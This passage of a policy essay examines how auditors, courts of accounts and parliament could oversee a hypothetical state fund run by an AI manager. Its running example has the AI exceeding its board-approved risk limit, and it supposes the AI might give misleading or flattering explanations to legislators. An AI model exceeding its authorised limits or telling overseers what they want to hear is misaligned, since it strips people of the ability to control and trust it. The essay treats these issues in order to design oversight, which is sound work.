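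Suppose the fund pays 3% of its reported value, or 120 billion, into a state budget of 480 billion each year. That is a quarter of the budget, about the same share as in Norway. In the earlier valuation example, auditors could neither confirm nor refute 133 billion of the fund's value. If they found that it did not exist, the annual payment would fall by 4 billion, and parliament would have to raise taxes, borrow or cut spending.

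If parliament cut all spending by the same percentage, an audit office with a budget of 100 million would lose about 830,000, or eight auditors' salaries. This conflict of interest is familiar, because auditors who examine a tax authority are also paid from taxes. The legislators' conflict is more serious, because they would have to defend the 4 billion gap to voters and they also decide the audit office's budget.

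The fund might also pay every adult a dividend of 2,000 a year. Conflict rules usually require officials with a financial interest to step aside, but here that would leave nobody to do the audit. The temptation to overlook losses would be small, because if dividends fell in line with the fund's value, writing off the 133 billion would cost each auditor about 67 a year. A bonus linked to the fund's returns would be far more dangerous, but ordinary rules could ban it.

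Other ties would affect particular people and companies.

| Who depends on the fund | What existing kinds of rules can do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor with shares or a relative in a fund-owned company | Require the auditor to declare the interest, sell the shares or leave the case | Far more cases than usual |
| A private audit firm that earns most of its fees from such companies | Limit dependence on one client, if the rules count all the fund's companies together | Perhaps no large domestic firm would qualify |
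| The company that supplies the audit office's AI | Exclude suppliers that the fund controls | Some suppliers would still sell mainly to the fund's companies or share a model with the AI manager |
| A newspaper that lives on advertising from such companies | Make it disclose its owners and largest advertisers | Every newspaper could have the same reason to ignore a critical audit |
| An auditor who may want a job in industry | Impose a waiting period before the new job | The wait would cover most private employers |

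The hardest problem is that auditors may later want jobs at companies the fund owns. If those companies provided 60% of private-sector jobs, an auditor who applied for five private-sector jobs at random would have a 99% chance of applying to at least one of them. The chance could be higher, because a fund that owned 60% of the country's capital might own 60% of every company.

The state could pay auditors during a waiting period. If 40 of the 500 staff left each year and each received 100,000 a year for two years, this would cost 8 million a year. The waiting period would delay a reward for a lenient audit, but it would do little to change the incentives of a 40-year-old auditor who expected to spend the next 25 years in the same job market.

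In an ordinary economy, an auditor who offends one company can work for its competitor. If one fund owned most firms, its AI manager would help choose the boards of both. Company managers who wanted the fund's support might then reject the auditor without being told to. This is the main new tie between the auditor and the fund, and a declaration of interests would not remove it.

### Whom auditors of state-owned industry answer to

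China and Singapore have long audited large state investments. China's constitution puts the National Audit Office under the direction of the premier and protects it from interference by other government bodies. The office audits state-owned companies and has authority over their managers, but it answers to the government that owns them. An office like this could catch an executive stealing from the example fund, but it would struggle to expose a secret instruction from the premier.

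In Singapore, the Auditor-General audits GIC, which invests the government's reserves, while a private firm audits Temasek, a state-owned investment company with large domestic holdings. The president appoints the Auditor-General on the prime minister's advice but can reject the nominee. The Auditor-General's reports go to the president, who presents them to parliament. This arrangement gives the Auditor-General some protection from the prime minister, provided the president is willing to oppose the prime minister. A private auditor of the example fund would have less protection, since the fund's companies could be the auditor's main source of income.

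### Safeguards

A budget formula in the constitution would prevent annual threats like those GAO has faced. GAO avoided the cuts proposed in 2025 because the Senate disagreed with the House, and a parliament with a single chamber would lack that protection. But a formula based on the fund's reported value would cut the office's budget when its auditors found losses. An office that received 0.0025% of the example fund's value would start with 100 million and lose 3.3 million, or 33 salaries, if its auditors wrote off the disputed 133 billion. That is about four times as many salaries as it would lose under an equal cut in public spending. It would be better to link the budget to average public pay and let parliament add money but not remove it. A guaranteed income could make the office complacent, so someone would still need to check how well it spent the money.

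An audit head who serves a single long term doesn't need to please anyone to win reappointment. GAO's experience shows that a long term does not help when the post is empty or when politicians ignore the selection process. The law could invalidate any appointment from outside the commission's list, and give the post to the commission's first choice if it stayed vacant for six months.

A board would reduce the damage from one bad appointment. If five members served single ten-year terms and one seat opened every two years, a government in office for four years would normally choose only two members. OECD/IDI's report gives the European Court of Auditors as an example of staggered terms. A board may take longer to act than a single head, so one member would need the power to start an urgent investigation.

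Foreign auditors live outside the country and receive no dividend from the fund. They could draw 50 serious findings at random from the audit office's working papers and check whether each one reached a published report. If the office had suppressed a tenth of its serious findings, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one that was suppressed. The foreign auditors would need the right to choose the papers themselves, and they could still miss a subject that the office had never dared to investigate.

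Foreign support has limits too. The OECD reports that IDI opened 18 cases about threats to audit offices between 2018 and 2025 and issued seven statements of concern. Such statements can embarrass a government but cannot reinstate a dismissed auditor.

A second auditor would help if the two offices answered to different people. Suppose each misses or suppresses 20% of serious problems. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only 4% of problems. If the same minister can threaten both, they could fail on the same 20%, and each could blame the other. Parliament's opposition parties could choose the head of the second office, and a separate fund invested abroad could provide its budget.

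Citizens could also elect the auditor. This would take the choice away from the government, but fund-owned companies could pay for campaigns, and voters might favor a candidate who promised never to endanger the dividend.

Choosing auditors by lot from a list of qualified people would remove the campaign. Suppose 30% of the people on the list are unwilling to criticise the fund. A single auditor drawn at random has a 30% chance of being unwilling, but a panel of 15 has only a 5% chance of having an unwilling majority. If 60% are unwilling, which is plausible when most people on the list depend on the fund's companies, that chance rises to 79%. A lottery would be safer for assigning auditors to individual companies at short notice, because a company would have little time to offer its auditor a job.

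## Sanctions by courts of accounts and reports by parliamentary audit offices

Even a fully independent auditor may have no power to punish anyone. Courts of accounts, such as those in France, Italy and Brazil, can fine officials or order them to repay money, while parliamentary audit offices, such as those in the United Kingdom and Norway, report to parliament and leave any punishment to others. South Africa has combined the two models since 2019.

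One finding about the example fund shows how much the choice matters. The board had approved a one-in-twenty chance of losing 10% of the fund in a year, but the AI manager had learned to run the fund with the same chance of losing 15%. The operator's monthly risk reports showed the 15% figure for eight months, but its chief executive, who earns 300,000 a year, never compared them with the board's minutes. Markets then fell and the fund lost 450 billion. It would have lost 300 billion at the approved level of risk, so the auditors put the cost of the unauthorised risk at 150 billion.

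### Fines in France

Since January 2023 France has had a single liability regime for the officials who order public spending and the accountants who make the payments. Auditors who suspect an offence refer it to a prosecutor, who can bring the case before judges at the Cour des comptes. Defendants can appeal to a special financial court and then, on points of law, to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court.

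The main offence is a serious breach of the rules that causes a significant financial loss. Others include spending without authority, giving someone an unjustified advantage and failing to produce accounts. Fines can reach six months' pay, or one month's for more formal offences such as spending without authority. The court also publishes the decision in the official journal, according to slides by the Chambre régionale des comptes Bretagne (2025), a regional audit chamber.

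Two early cases resemble the finding about the example fund. The director of Strasbourg's tourist office committed nearly €610,000, about 20 times the €30,000 he could approve, and paid a fine of €1,500. The director of a public lender in Bordeaux and his deputy paid fines of €20,000 and €10,000, partly for granting loans that exposed the lender to significant risks. Both cases appear in RYDGE Conseil's *La réforme de la responsabilité financière des gestionnaires publics 3 ans après* (2025).

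The operator's chief executive would face a fine of at most 150,000, a millionth of the loss. The prosecutor would also have to show that the loss was significant, which French judges have assessed against the organisation's budget. In one case they accepted a loss of €44,000 as significant for a body with an operating budget of €1.5 million. The same proportion of the example fund's assets would be 117 billion. The loss from the unauthorised risk would qualify, but a trading fault that cost 1 billion would not, so a law for the fund would need to set the threshold as a sum of money.

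A 2025 ruling in the Cour des comptes' *Arrêts, avis et communications des juridictions financières* (2026) suggests that the ministry could not protect the chief executive by approving the 15% figure afterwards. The chair of an animal welfare foundation had bought property without the board's approval. The board later declared its support, but the judges ruled that this could not erase the offence. They held the chair responsible for the purchases and cleared the foundation's director because he had acted on her instructions.

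The judges also reduced the blame on both defendants because the board had never raised the alarm. By the same reasoning, the operator at the example fund would receive a lighter penalty whenever the board neglected its work, so the law would need to let judges penalise the board too.

### Damages in Italy and suspension in Brazil

Italy's Court of Auditors orders officials to compensate the state for losses they cause intentionally or through gross negligence. *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (2026) made this harder. Under this law, gross negligence includes a manifest violation of the law. Unless the official acted intentionally, the court may now award no more than 30% of the loss or two years' pay, whichever is lower.

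The first cap would leave the operator's chief executive owing 45 billion, and the second would reduce that to 600,000. Nobody could repay the full loss, so at this scale the Italian court could deter bad management but not compensate the public for it. The caps matter more in ordinary cases, where an official might be able to repay most of the money. Rebecchi (2026), one of the court's regional prosecutors, reports in *Relazione del Procuratore regionale Paolo Luigi Rebecchi* that the law has already affected which claims prosecutors can bring and how large they are.

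Brazil's constitution also lets its court of accounts intervene before all the money is spent. The court can give a public body a deadline to comply with the law, and suspend the unlawful act if the body does nothing. If the unlawful act is a contract, Congress decides first whether to suspend it, but the court may rule if neither Congress nor the government acts within 90 days. The court can also fine officials in proportion to the loss.

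A court of accounts like Brazil's could order the example fund's operator to bring the risk back to 10% by Friday, and could suspend the setting if the operator refused. The decision to cancel the supplier's contract would go to the legislature first.

### Fear of signing

The main complaint about such courts is that officials who might have to pay for a mistake delay decisions, ask for unnecessary legal opinions or refuse to sign. Italians call this *paura della firma*, "fear of signing". *Responsabilità amministrativa burocrazia difensiva e strumenti di riduzione dell'addebito* (2026) discusses it as one of the reasons for Italy's reform. In France, a senator complained in May 2025 that the new regime inhibited officials and discouraged innovation. Even the court's prosecutors, the Parquet général près la Cour des comptes, accept in *Gestionnaires publics* that the regime's punitive nature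 may worry managers.

These statements show that people believe the problem exists, but they do not measure it. *La (ennesima) riforma della Corte dei conti* explains that the Italian reform gives political office-holders more protection, so politicians also had their own reasons to support it. French fines are small, but officials may fear legal bills more, because the Conseil d'État ruled in January 2025 that employers do not have to provide legal protection to officials prosecuted before the Cour des comptes.

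Italy has tried to make inaction riskier for officials than action. During the pandemic it made them liable for harmful decisions only if they intended the harm, but they remained liable for gross negligence as well if they failed to act. Faster decisions afterwards would not prove that the change had worked by reducing officials' fear of liability, because emergency rules and EU recovery money also changed their work in the same period. The 2026 law adds fines for officials responsible for delays of more than 10% on projects linked to the EU recovery plan.

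An AI manager would create a new form of this problem. Employees could be blamed for overriding it, but would have signed nothing if they let it run. If stopping a purchase could cost someone two years' pay and ignoring a warning carried no penalty, staff would rarely intervene. The temporary Italian rule would suit the operator well, because it would protect an honest intervention that turned out badly but not a grossly negligent failure to read eight risk reports.

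### Publicity in the parliamentary model

A parliamentary audit office would publish its finding with the replies of the operator and the ministry, and the public accounts committee could then question the chief executive. The auditors would need enough evidence for reasonable assurance that the AI manager had exceeded the approved risk, but would not have to prove that anyone had committed an offence. They could therefore criticise lawful but careless conduct, as well as the ministry's vague instruction to take "moderate" risk.

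Publicity can cost a chief executive more than a French fine. If the hearing forced the chief executive to resign and finding another job took two years, the lost salary would be 600,000. But this penalty depends on politics and luck. Norway's auditors could criticise a fee of 500 million kroner, which any newspaper reader would understand, while a loss tolerance set at the wrong level is harder to turn into a headline. A government with a large majority can also ignore a critical report.

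The parliamentary model also gives the accused less protection. A French defendant can appeal against a fine of €1,500, but a manager whose career ends after a critical report from a parliamentary audit office can usually respond only through a reply printed in that report.

### South Africa's hybrid

South Africa's Auditor-General could only report problems and recommend improvements until 2019, when the Government Gazette's *Public Audit Amendment Act, 2018* (2018) gave the office power over "material irregularities". The Act's definition covers illegality, fraud, theft and breaches of duty that cause, or are likely to cause, a material financial loss, the loss or misuse of an important public resource, or substantial harm. The Auditor-General can therefore act before any money is lost, whereas the main French offence applies only after a loss.

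The Auditor-General first recommends a remedy to the accounting officer, the official in charge of a public body's finances. If the official does not carry it out, the Auditor-General issues a binding order, which must require any loss to be recovered from whoever was responsible. An official who still fails to comply can receive a certificate of debt, a demand to repay the loss personally. Under the *Public Audit Act, 2004 (Act No. 25 of 2004)* (2004), the official can first object in writing and then in person to an advisory panel. The responsible minister or mayor must collect the money.

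The Auditor-General of South Africa (AGSA) issued its first certificate of debt in late 2025. It ordered the manager of a district municipality to repay 4.6 million rand because he or she had not stopped a company supplying water by tanker from overcharging for three years. *AGSA warns against reliance on certificates of debt for municipal accountability* (Qoyo, 2026) reports that this was still the only certificate by June 2026. An AGSA official told provincial legislators that if a case gets to a certificate of debt, "it means the system has failed."

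The earlier stages have produced far more money. The audit office told parliament in 2024 that the process had recovered 1.55 billion rand, was recovering another 1.14 billion and had prevented losses of 0.78 billion. Parliament welcomed the results (Parliament of South Africa, 2024). The certificate's 4.6 million rand is about 0.1% of those three amounts combined. The threat of personal debt may explain much of the difference, but the figures are the office's own, and some bodies would have recovered money anyway.

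General financial management remains poor. Only 39 municipalities, or 15%, had clean audits in 2024-25, as allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported. Auditors gave 61% an unqualified opinion on their accounts, a level last reached in 2015-16, before the new powers existed. Of 417 national and provincial bodies, 151 had clean audits, according to SAnews' *Government urged to strengthen accountability* (2026).

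The Auditor-General can also refer cases to investigators, but this route is slow. By May 2026, a special investigating unit had received 32 cases and finished eight, recovering just over 6.3 million rand. Parliament of South Africa (2026) complained about the delays. The unit cannot begin an investigation until the president authorises it on a minister's advice. A similar rule at the example fund would let the government delay an investigation of its own secret request.

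The Dullah Omar Institute's *The Auditor-General's new teeth in action* identifies two more weaknesses. A manager who leaves before the certificate arrives escapes it, and some municipalities have rotated managers for this reason. The law also puts the burden on administrators and largely spares the politicians who influence their decisions.

The table follows the example fund's unauthorised risk through four systems.

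| System | Who decides | What they must establish | How the accused can respond | What the chief executive could face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Judges | An offence defined in law | Appeal to two higher courts | A fine of up to 150,000 |
| Italy | Judges | A loss caused intentionally or by gross negligence | Appeal within the Court of Auditors | Damages of up to 600,000, if not intentional |
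| Parliamentary model | Auditors judge; parliament and the board decide what to do | That the risk exceeded what the board had approved | A published reply | Criticism and perhaps dismissal |
| South Africa | The Auditor-General | A material irregularity, and a failure to correct it | Written and oral objections | A personal debt for the loss, if the chief executive is the accounting officer |

The South African process suits an AI manager best, because it penalises people for failing to fix a problem once they know about it. Auditors would not have to prove that the chief executive could have predicted what the system would learn. But no individual could pay a debt of 150 billion, so the law would need a cap like Italy's. Liability should also stay with whoever held the post when the order went unanswered, even if that person later resigns.

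### Whom to sanction when software decided

A sanction is fair only if the person neglected a duty, had reason to expect harm, and could have prevented it. Four parties might be responsible for the 15% figure.

| Party | Fault | Foresight | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Approved 10% but never asked for proof that the AI manager was using it | Knew that training can produce unexpected behaviour | Could order a test or withdraw the AI manager's authority |
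| Minister | Wrote "moderate" without defining it | Could expect someone else to choose the number | Could change the mandate, but not the settings |
| Operator | Did not compare its own reports with the minutes | Had the figure for eight months | Could lower the risk the same day |
| Supplier | None, unless it hid a known weakness or made an unannounced change | Depends on what its tests had shown | Could retrain the model, but may never have seen the board's minutes |

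The case against the operator is the strongest, but the board also failed to check. The minister wrote a poor mandate, and parliament is the natural place to answer for that. French prosecutors could not bring this case against a minister, because their regime does not cover members of the government.

If the chief executive had reported the 15% and the board had told the operator to carry on, the blame would shift to the board under the reasoning in the French foundation case. If the supplier had found in testing that the model took more risk than its instructions allowed and had not disclosed it, the supplier would deserve most of the blame. A court of accounts may have no authority over a private supplier, in which case the fund would have to sue for breach of contract.

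Sometimes nobody will have been at fault. The tests might have been thorough, and the risk reports might have shown 10% because the software that wrote them made the same mistake as the AI manager. Fining someone in such a case would be unfair and would discourage competent people from taking the job. The contract could instead require the supplier to return its fee for any year in which the system exceeded its authority, regardless of fault. Returning the fee of 1 billion would not cover the loss, but it would give the supplier a reason to look for such errors.

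### Measures against the system

Punishing people leaves the AI manager as it was. Four kinds of order would change what it can do.

| Measure | Effect on the 15% problem | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Stops new decisions | The fund keeps its risky holdings |
| Narrower limits | Allows only trades that reduce risk until it is back to 10% | Someone has to measure risk correctly |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Removes the fault if a recent update caused it | The old version may have other faults, and past trades remain |
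| Replacement | Removes this model for good | Takes months, and the new system has no record |

Suspending the AI manager would do little to protect the fund, because it would still hold the same shares and owe the same debts, and nobody would be able to sell the shares quickly. An order permitting only risk-reducing trades would address the danger directly, though the fund would have to sell slowly to avoid pushing prices down.

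A halt also costs the fund money. If the AI manager's decisions normally earn 10 billion a year more than leaving the holdings alone, a halt costs 40 million for each of the year's 250 trading days. The trading fault that costs 4 million a day would therefore not justify a complete halt, even if the auditors were certain of it. Correcting the setting would cost much less.

The excess risk is more serious. A one-in-twenty chance of losing an extra 200 billion in a year has an expected cost of about 10 billion, or 40 million a day. An order is worth making if

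*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the auditors are right, *L* is the daily loss the order would prevent and *C* is its daily cost. If narrower limits cost 5 million a day and removed the whole excess risk, the auditors would need to be only 12.5% sure. A full halt would barely break even if they were completely sure, and only if it removed the risk, which it would not.

A mistaken order could cost far more in a crisis. The example fund might be the only large buyer left in its home market, and a halt could frighten other investors into selling. If this reduced the fund's value by 1%, the loss would be 40 billion. Companies waiting for the AI manager to renew their loans might also be unable to pay their staff.

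### Who should be able to order a halt

The operator must always be able to stop its own system, and should have a duty to do so when it discovers a serious fault. It may hesitate, because it would be admitting a mistake and could reduce its returns. A minister would have the opposite temptation, and could halt the AI manager to block an unpopular factory closure before an election. A judge is more independent than either, but would probably need expert advice and several days to decide.

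The audit office has the evidence and can act quickly, but if it set the system's limits for long, it would end up auditing its own decisions. The law could let it impose risk-reducing limits that lapse after three working days unless a judge extends them. Only the board or the judge could order a full halt or a replacement. Brazil already divides powers in a similar way. Its court of accounts can suspend an act, but Congress has the first decision on a contract.

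With this division, a wrong order by the audit office would cost about 15 million in normal markets. A ten-day halt mistakenly ordered by a judge would cost 400 million, four times the audit office's annual budget of 100 million. Making the office pay compensation would only move public money from one account to another, and might bankrupt the office. A second audit office could instead publish the cost of each order and whether the evidence had justified it. Individual auditors should be personally liable only for acting in bad faith, because otherwise they would have a personal reason to fear signing orders.

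## Whether audit recommendations are carried out

Most audit offices can only recommend changes, so their influence depends on whether the organisations they audit carry them out. American, Dutch and British auditors all publish high success rates, but each office counts something different.

### What the success rates count

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* puts the share of recommendations that agencies have implemented at 77%, against a target of 80%. The rate was 70% the year before, when GAO counted what agencies had done after four years. It now counts what they have done after five, because the government's problems increasingly involve several agencies and take longer to fix. The reason is sensible, but the extra year could account for the whole rise. GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in 2025 and 1,173 in 2026. The five-year rate for the 2026 group won't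 be available until 2031.

The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2023 that 71% of its recommendations led to action by a minister or state secretary. Such action can leave the problem unsolved, since a minister might order a review that changes nothing.

The British figure is the highest, but it uses the least demanding measure because it counts recommendations that the government accepted, whether or not it carried them out. According to the National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the government accepted or partially accepted 96% of the office's recommendations in the six years to March 2025.

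Suppose auditors make 100 recommendations to the example fund's operator. The operator accepts 96, starts work on 80 and finishes 60, and 40 of the finished changes solve the problems the auditors found. The audit office could truthfully publish a success rate of 96%, 80%, 60% or 40%.

### How a good rate can hide a bad result

In 2018 the UK's public accounts committee called the number of empty homes for military families "scandalous". It told the Ministry of Defence to have no more than 10% empty within three years, and the government agreed. But HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) shows that 8,926 of the 47,045 homes, or 19%, were still empty in September 2025. Some were under repair or kept free for families who were moving. The deadline has slipped from March 2022 to November 2026. When an audited body objects openly, as the Dutch police did to their algorithm audit,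 parliament at least knows that there is a dispute.

British governments say they eventually carry out most of the recommendations they accept. The same progress report lists about 110 of the committee's reports from the 2017-19 session as completed and two as unfinished.

Much of the information about whether recommendations are carried out comes from the organisations that the auditors criticised. The National Audit Office's *Request for information about NAO Recommendations Tracker* (2024) explains that the office sends each audited body a spreadsheet of its recommendations twice a year. The body chooses from a list of answers to say whether it has accepted and implemented each one. Auditors then ask for some evidence and record whether they can confirm the answer. This is better than taking the body's word, but much less thorough than a new audit.

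Counting partially addressed recommendations can also raise the reported rate. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) says that Congress and agencies had "fully or partially addressed" 77% of its proposals for reducing duplication and saving money, and had fully addressed 72%.

The percentage of recommendations implemented counts a new training course the same as a new law. In May 2025 GAO had 39 priority recommendations for the Department of Homeland Security. By July 2026 the department had implemented five, and GAO had closed two that no longer applied, according to HSToday's *GAO* (2026). GAO gives priority status only to unimplemented recommendations, so the list includes difficult ones. They can also be valuable. GAO estimates that implementing all its open recommendations could bring financial benefits of $132 billion to $251 billion, roughly two to four times what it recorded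 in fiscal 2025.

To speed up implementation, GAO meets with officials to find out why recommendations are overdue. In 2025 it also wrote to the heads of 31 departments and agencies about priority recommendations. The effect of these letters is hard to measure because GAO sends them about the most important unfinished work, which agencies might treat differently even without a letter. An audit office could measure the effect by taking a group of similar overdue recommendations and randomly choosing which ones to send letters about.

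### How a public accounts committee works

Parliament can apply pressure that auditors cannot. The UK's public accounts committee has members from several parties and a chair from the opposition. It takes most of its subjects from National Audit Office reports, and it usually questions a department's accounting officer rather than the minister.

The committee then publishes its own recommendations. The government replies to each one through the Treasury, saying whether it agrees and giving a target date. The Treasury later publishes progress reports, and the committee can recall officials if it is not satisfied, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury minutes progress report*.

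A hearing can produce a promise that is easy to check. The share of audited accounts that the government published before parliament's summer break rose from 55% in 2024 to 64% in 2025. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents, reports that James Bowler, a senior official, committed at a hearing in March 2026 to reaching 70% that year. The improvement had begun before he made the promise, so it cannot all be attributed to the hearing.

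The committee's independence is limited because the governing party normally holds most of its seats, and members may not want to embarrass their own ministers. Its time is also short, and the 57 sessions that the National Audit Office supported in 2025-26 covered the whole of government. In the United States, GAO's senior staff testified to Congress 46 times in fiscal 2025, about half the target of 90, partly because committees were holding fewer hearings.

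### The inquiry into government AI

The National Audit Office published an audit of the British government's use of AI in March 2024. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee questioned two permanent secretaries (the officials who run departments) and the government's chief technology officer (Public Accounts Committee (2025)). The committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), published that March, concluded that old computer systems and poor data were putting AI adoption at risk, and that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust.

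In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government agreed to all 13 recommendations. Agreeing was fairly easy, because nine were for the government to publish its plans or write to the committee about them, and two were for the Cabinet Office to "consider" changes.

Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the science and technology department had postponed five of the 13.

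| What the committee wanted | First target | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A way to measure what old computer systems cost | January 2026 | Postponed to autumn 2026 |
| Checks on the money meant for fixing them | January 2026 | Postponed to autumn 2026 |
| A published approach to buying AI | January 2026 | Postponed to September 2026 |
| Progress on AI in each body's annual report | June 2026 | Postponed to December 2026 |
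| Digital and procurement experts in senior posts | June 2026 | Postponed to December 2026 |
| An explanation of how and when the digital skills gap would close | March 2026 | Declared complete |

The department blamed reorganisations and the time needed to find resources, and said it would still deliver everything. Some work was under way. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) describes officials checking that departments did not spend money meant for old systems on something else.

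The committee's chair wrote again about the skills recommendation in June, five weeks after the department had declared it complete. In reply, the department's permanent secretary, Mian (2026), said the government wanted digital specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5%. He also admitted, "We do not have clear AI demand forecasts". Without such forecasts, nobody can tell whether 10% would be enough. The committee had similar doubts about the government's response to a separate inquiry into technology suppliers. Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) states that the chair is not yet reassured that officials have fully dealt with some recommendations "marked as closed".

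The committee kept pressing and found a gap that a completion rate would have hidden, but the process was slow. The last of the new deadlines falls 33 months after the original audit, and the example fund's AI manager would make more than 137 million decisions in that time.

### Who would testify about the example fund

Suppose the audit office reports that the AI manager had been taking a one-in-twenty chance of losing 15% of the fund in a year, when the board had approved the same chance of losing only 10%. The committee would need to question at least the operator's chief executive, the board's chair, the minister and an executive from the supplier, because any of them might share the blame.

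The supplier may be a foreign company that parliament cannot summon, so the fund's contract should require the supplier to send a witness. The head of the audit office should also attend, as happens in the UK, to help members spot evasive technical answers. Members would have to save questions about planned trades for a private session.

### Questioning the AI manager in parliament

Members might also want to question the AI manager. It could discuss any of its decisions in detail without first consulting staff. But its explanations might leave out the real causes of a decision, as models' written reasoning often does. It might also tell members what they seemed to want to hear.

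A live hearing would be dangerous for markets too. If a member asked whether the fund planned to sell its bank shares, even a refusal to answer could start a panic. The chief executive might also try to pass difficult questions to the system.

A more useful approach would be for members to submit questions in advance and for auditors to put them to the version of the AI manager that made the decisions. The auditors could ask each question in 100 separate sessions, half with friendly wording and half with hostile wording. Suppose the AI manager says it knew about the board's 10% limit in 45 of the 50 friendly sessions but only 15 of the 50 hostile ones. The committee would learn that the answer depended on the wording and that it should rely on the log instead.

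The auditors could also test a hypothetical question by experiment, which they can't do with a human witness. If a member asked whether the AI manager would have taken less risk under a clearer mandate, the auditors could give a copy of the AI the clearer wording and see what it bought.

### Changing the mandate or the model

The audit office should recommend a result, such as no more than a one-in-twenty chance of losing over 10%, and leave the method to the operator. The National Audit Office avoids telling departments how to implement its recommendations because it might later have to audit its own advice.

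If the mandate caused the problem, the ministry would have to replace its instruction to take "moderate" risk with a number, and the legislature would vote on it. This could take years. GAO has asked Congress to consider more than 1,150 changes since 2000, and 277 were still open in April 2026 (GAO, 2026). The operator would then translate the new mandate into instructions, and auditors would compare those instructions with the mandate.

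If the model caused the problem, the operator could change its settings or ask the supplier to retrain it. The new version would need to pass tests before the board approved it for trading. Meanwhile, the operator could set a temporary risk limit.

### Testing whether the change worked

A follow-up audit checks what happened after a recommendation, and it should measure the results as well as review the paperwork. In 2021 GAO recommended better oversight of US pandemic loans to businesses. The lending agency introduced automated screening and checks against tax records, and in 2025 GAO found that the agency had saved $16.6 billion by rejecting ineligible or fraudulent applications.

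At the example fund, auditors could test some changes with a proper experiment. Take the wrong setting that makes the AI manager overpay by an average of 20 per decision, or 4 million a day. The operator could correct it for a randomly chosen half of the decisions for five days, which would give 500,000 decisions in each half. Suppose prices vary by about 2,000 per decision for unrelated reasons. If those variations are independent, chance would typically move the gap between the two averages by

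2,000 × √(2 / 500,000) = 4

A gap of 20 would therefore be strong evidence that the correction worked. The operator should leave half the decisions uncorrected only if it doubts the correction, because doing so would cost 10 million.

The risk target is harder to test, because it applies to the whole fund and a large annual loss is rare. Each evening, the operator could instead forecast the loss that the fund has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding the next day. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed the forecast about 12 or 13 times. If they did so 25 times, the system would probably be underestimating the fund's risk, though bad days tend to cluster in a crisis.

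Auditors should also look for side effects. A model retrained to take less risk might start closing factories it would previously have kept open. The auditors could repeat their experiment with a thousand imaginary factories to see whether the value the model placed on a job had changed. They would have to repeat the main tests whenever the supplier installed a new version, because an update could bring back a fault that the operator had already fixed.

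### Comply or explain

The law could give the operator a deadline to carry out each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. This approach, called "comply or explain", allows for the possibility that the auditors are wrong. If they told the AI manager to sell 200 billion of shares in a week to reduce risk, the operator might rightly reply that the sale would cause a crash.

The weakness is that an audited body can easily explain a delay instead of acting on the recommendation. The British science and technology department explained its delays to the committee and gave itself more time. At the example fund, the excess risk is expected to cost 40 million per trading day, so a delay of 30 trading days would have an expected cost of 1.2 billion.

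Deadlines should depend on the cost of waiting and the difficulty of the change. The operator might get five trading days to correct a setting and three months to retrain a model, provided it imposed a limit in the meantime. A new mandate might need a year. The operator could extend a deadline once, but any further extension would need a vote of the public accounts committee, after the audit office had published the likely cost of the delay.

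An operator that refused a recommendation would have to name the person who made the decision and say what evidence would change that person's mind. For example, if it refused to reduce risk because selling shares would cost 20 billion, the auditors could check that estimate against the prices the fund received in its next large sale.
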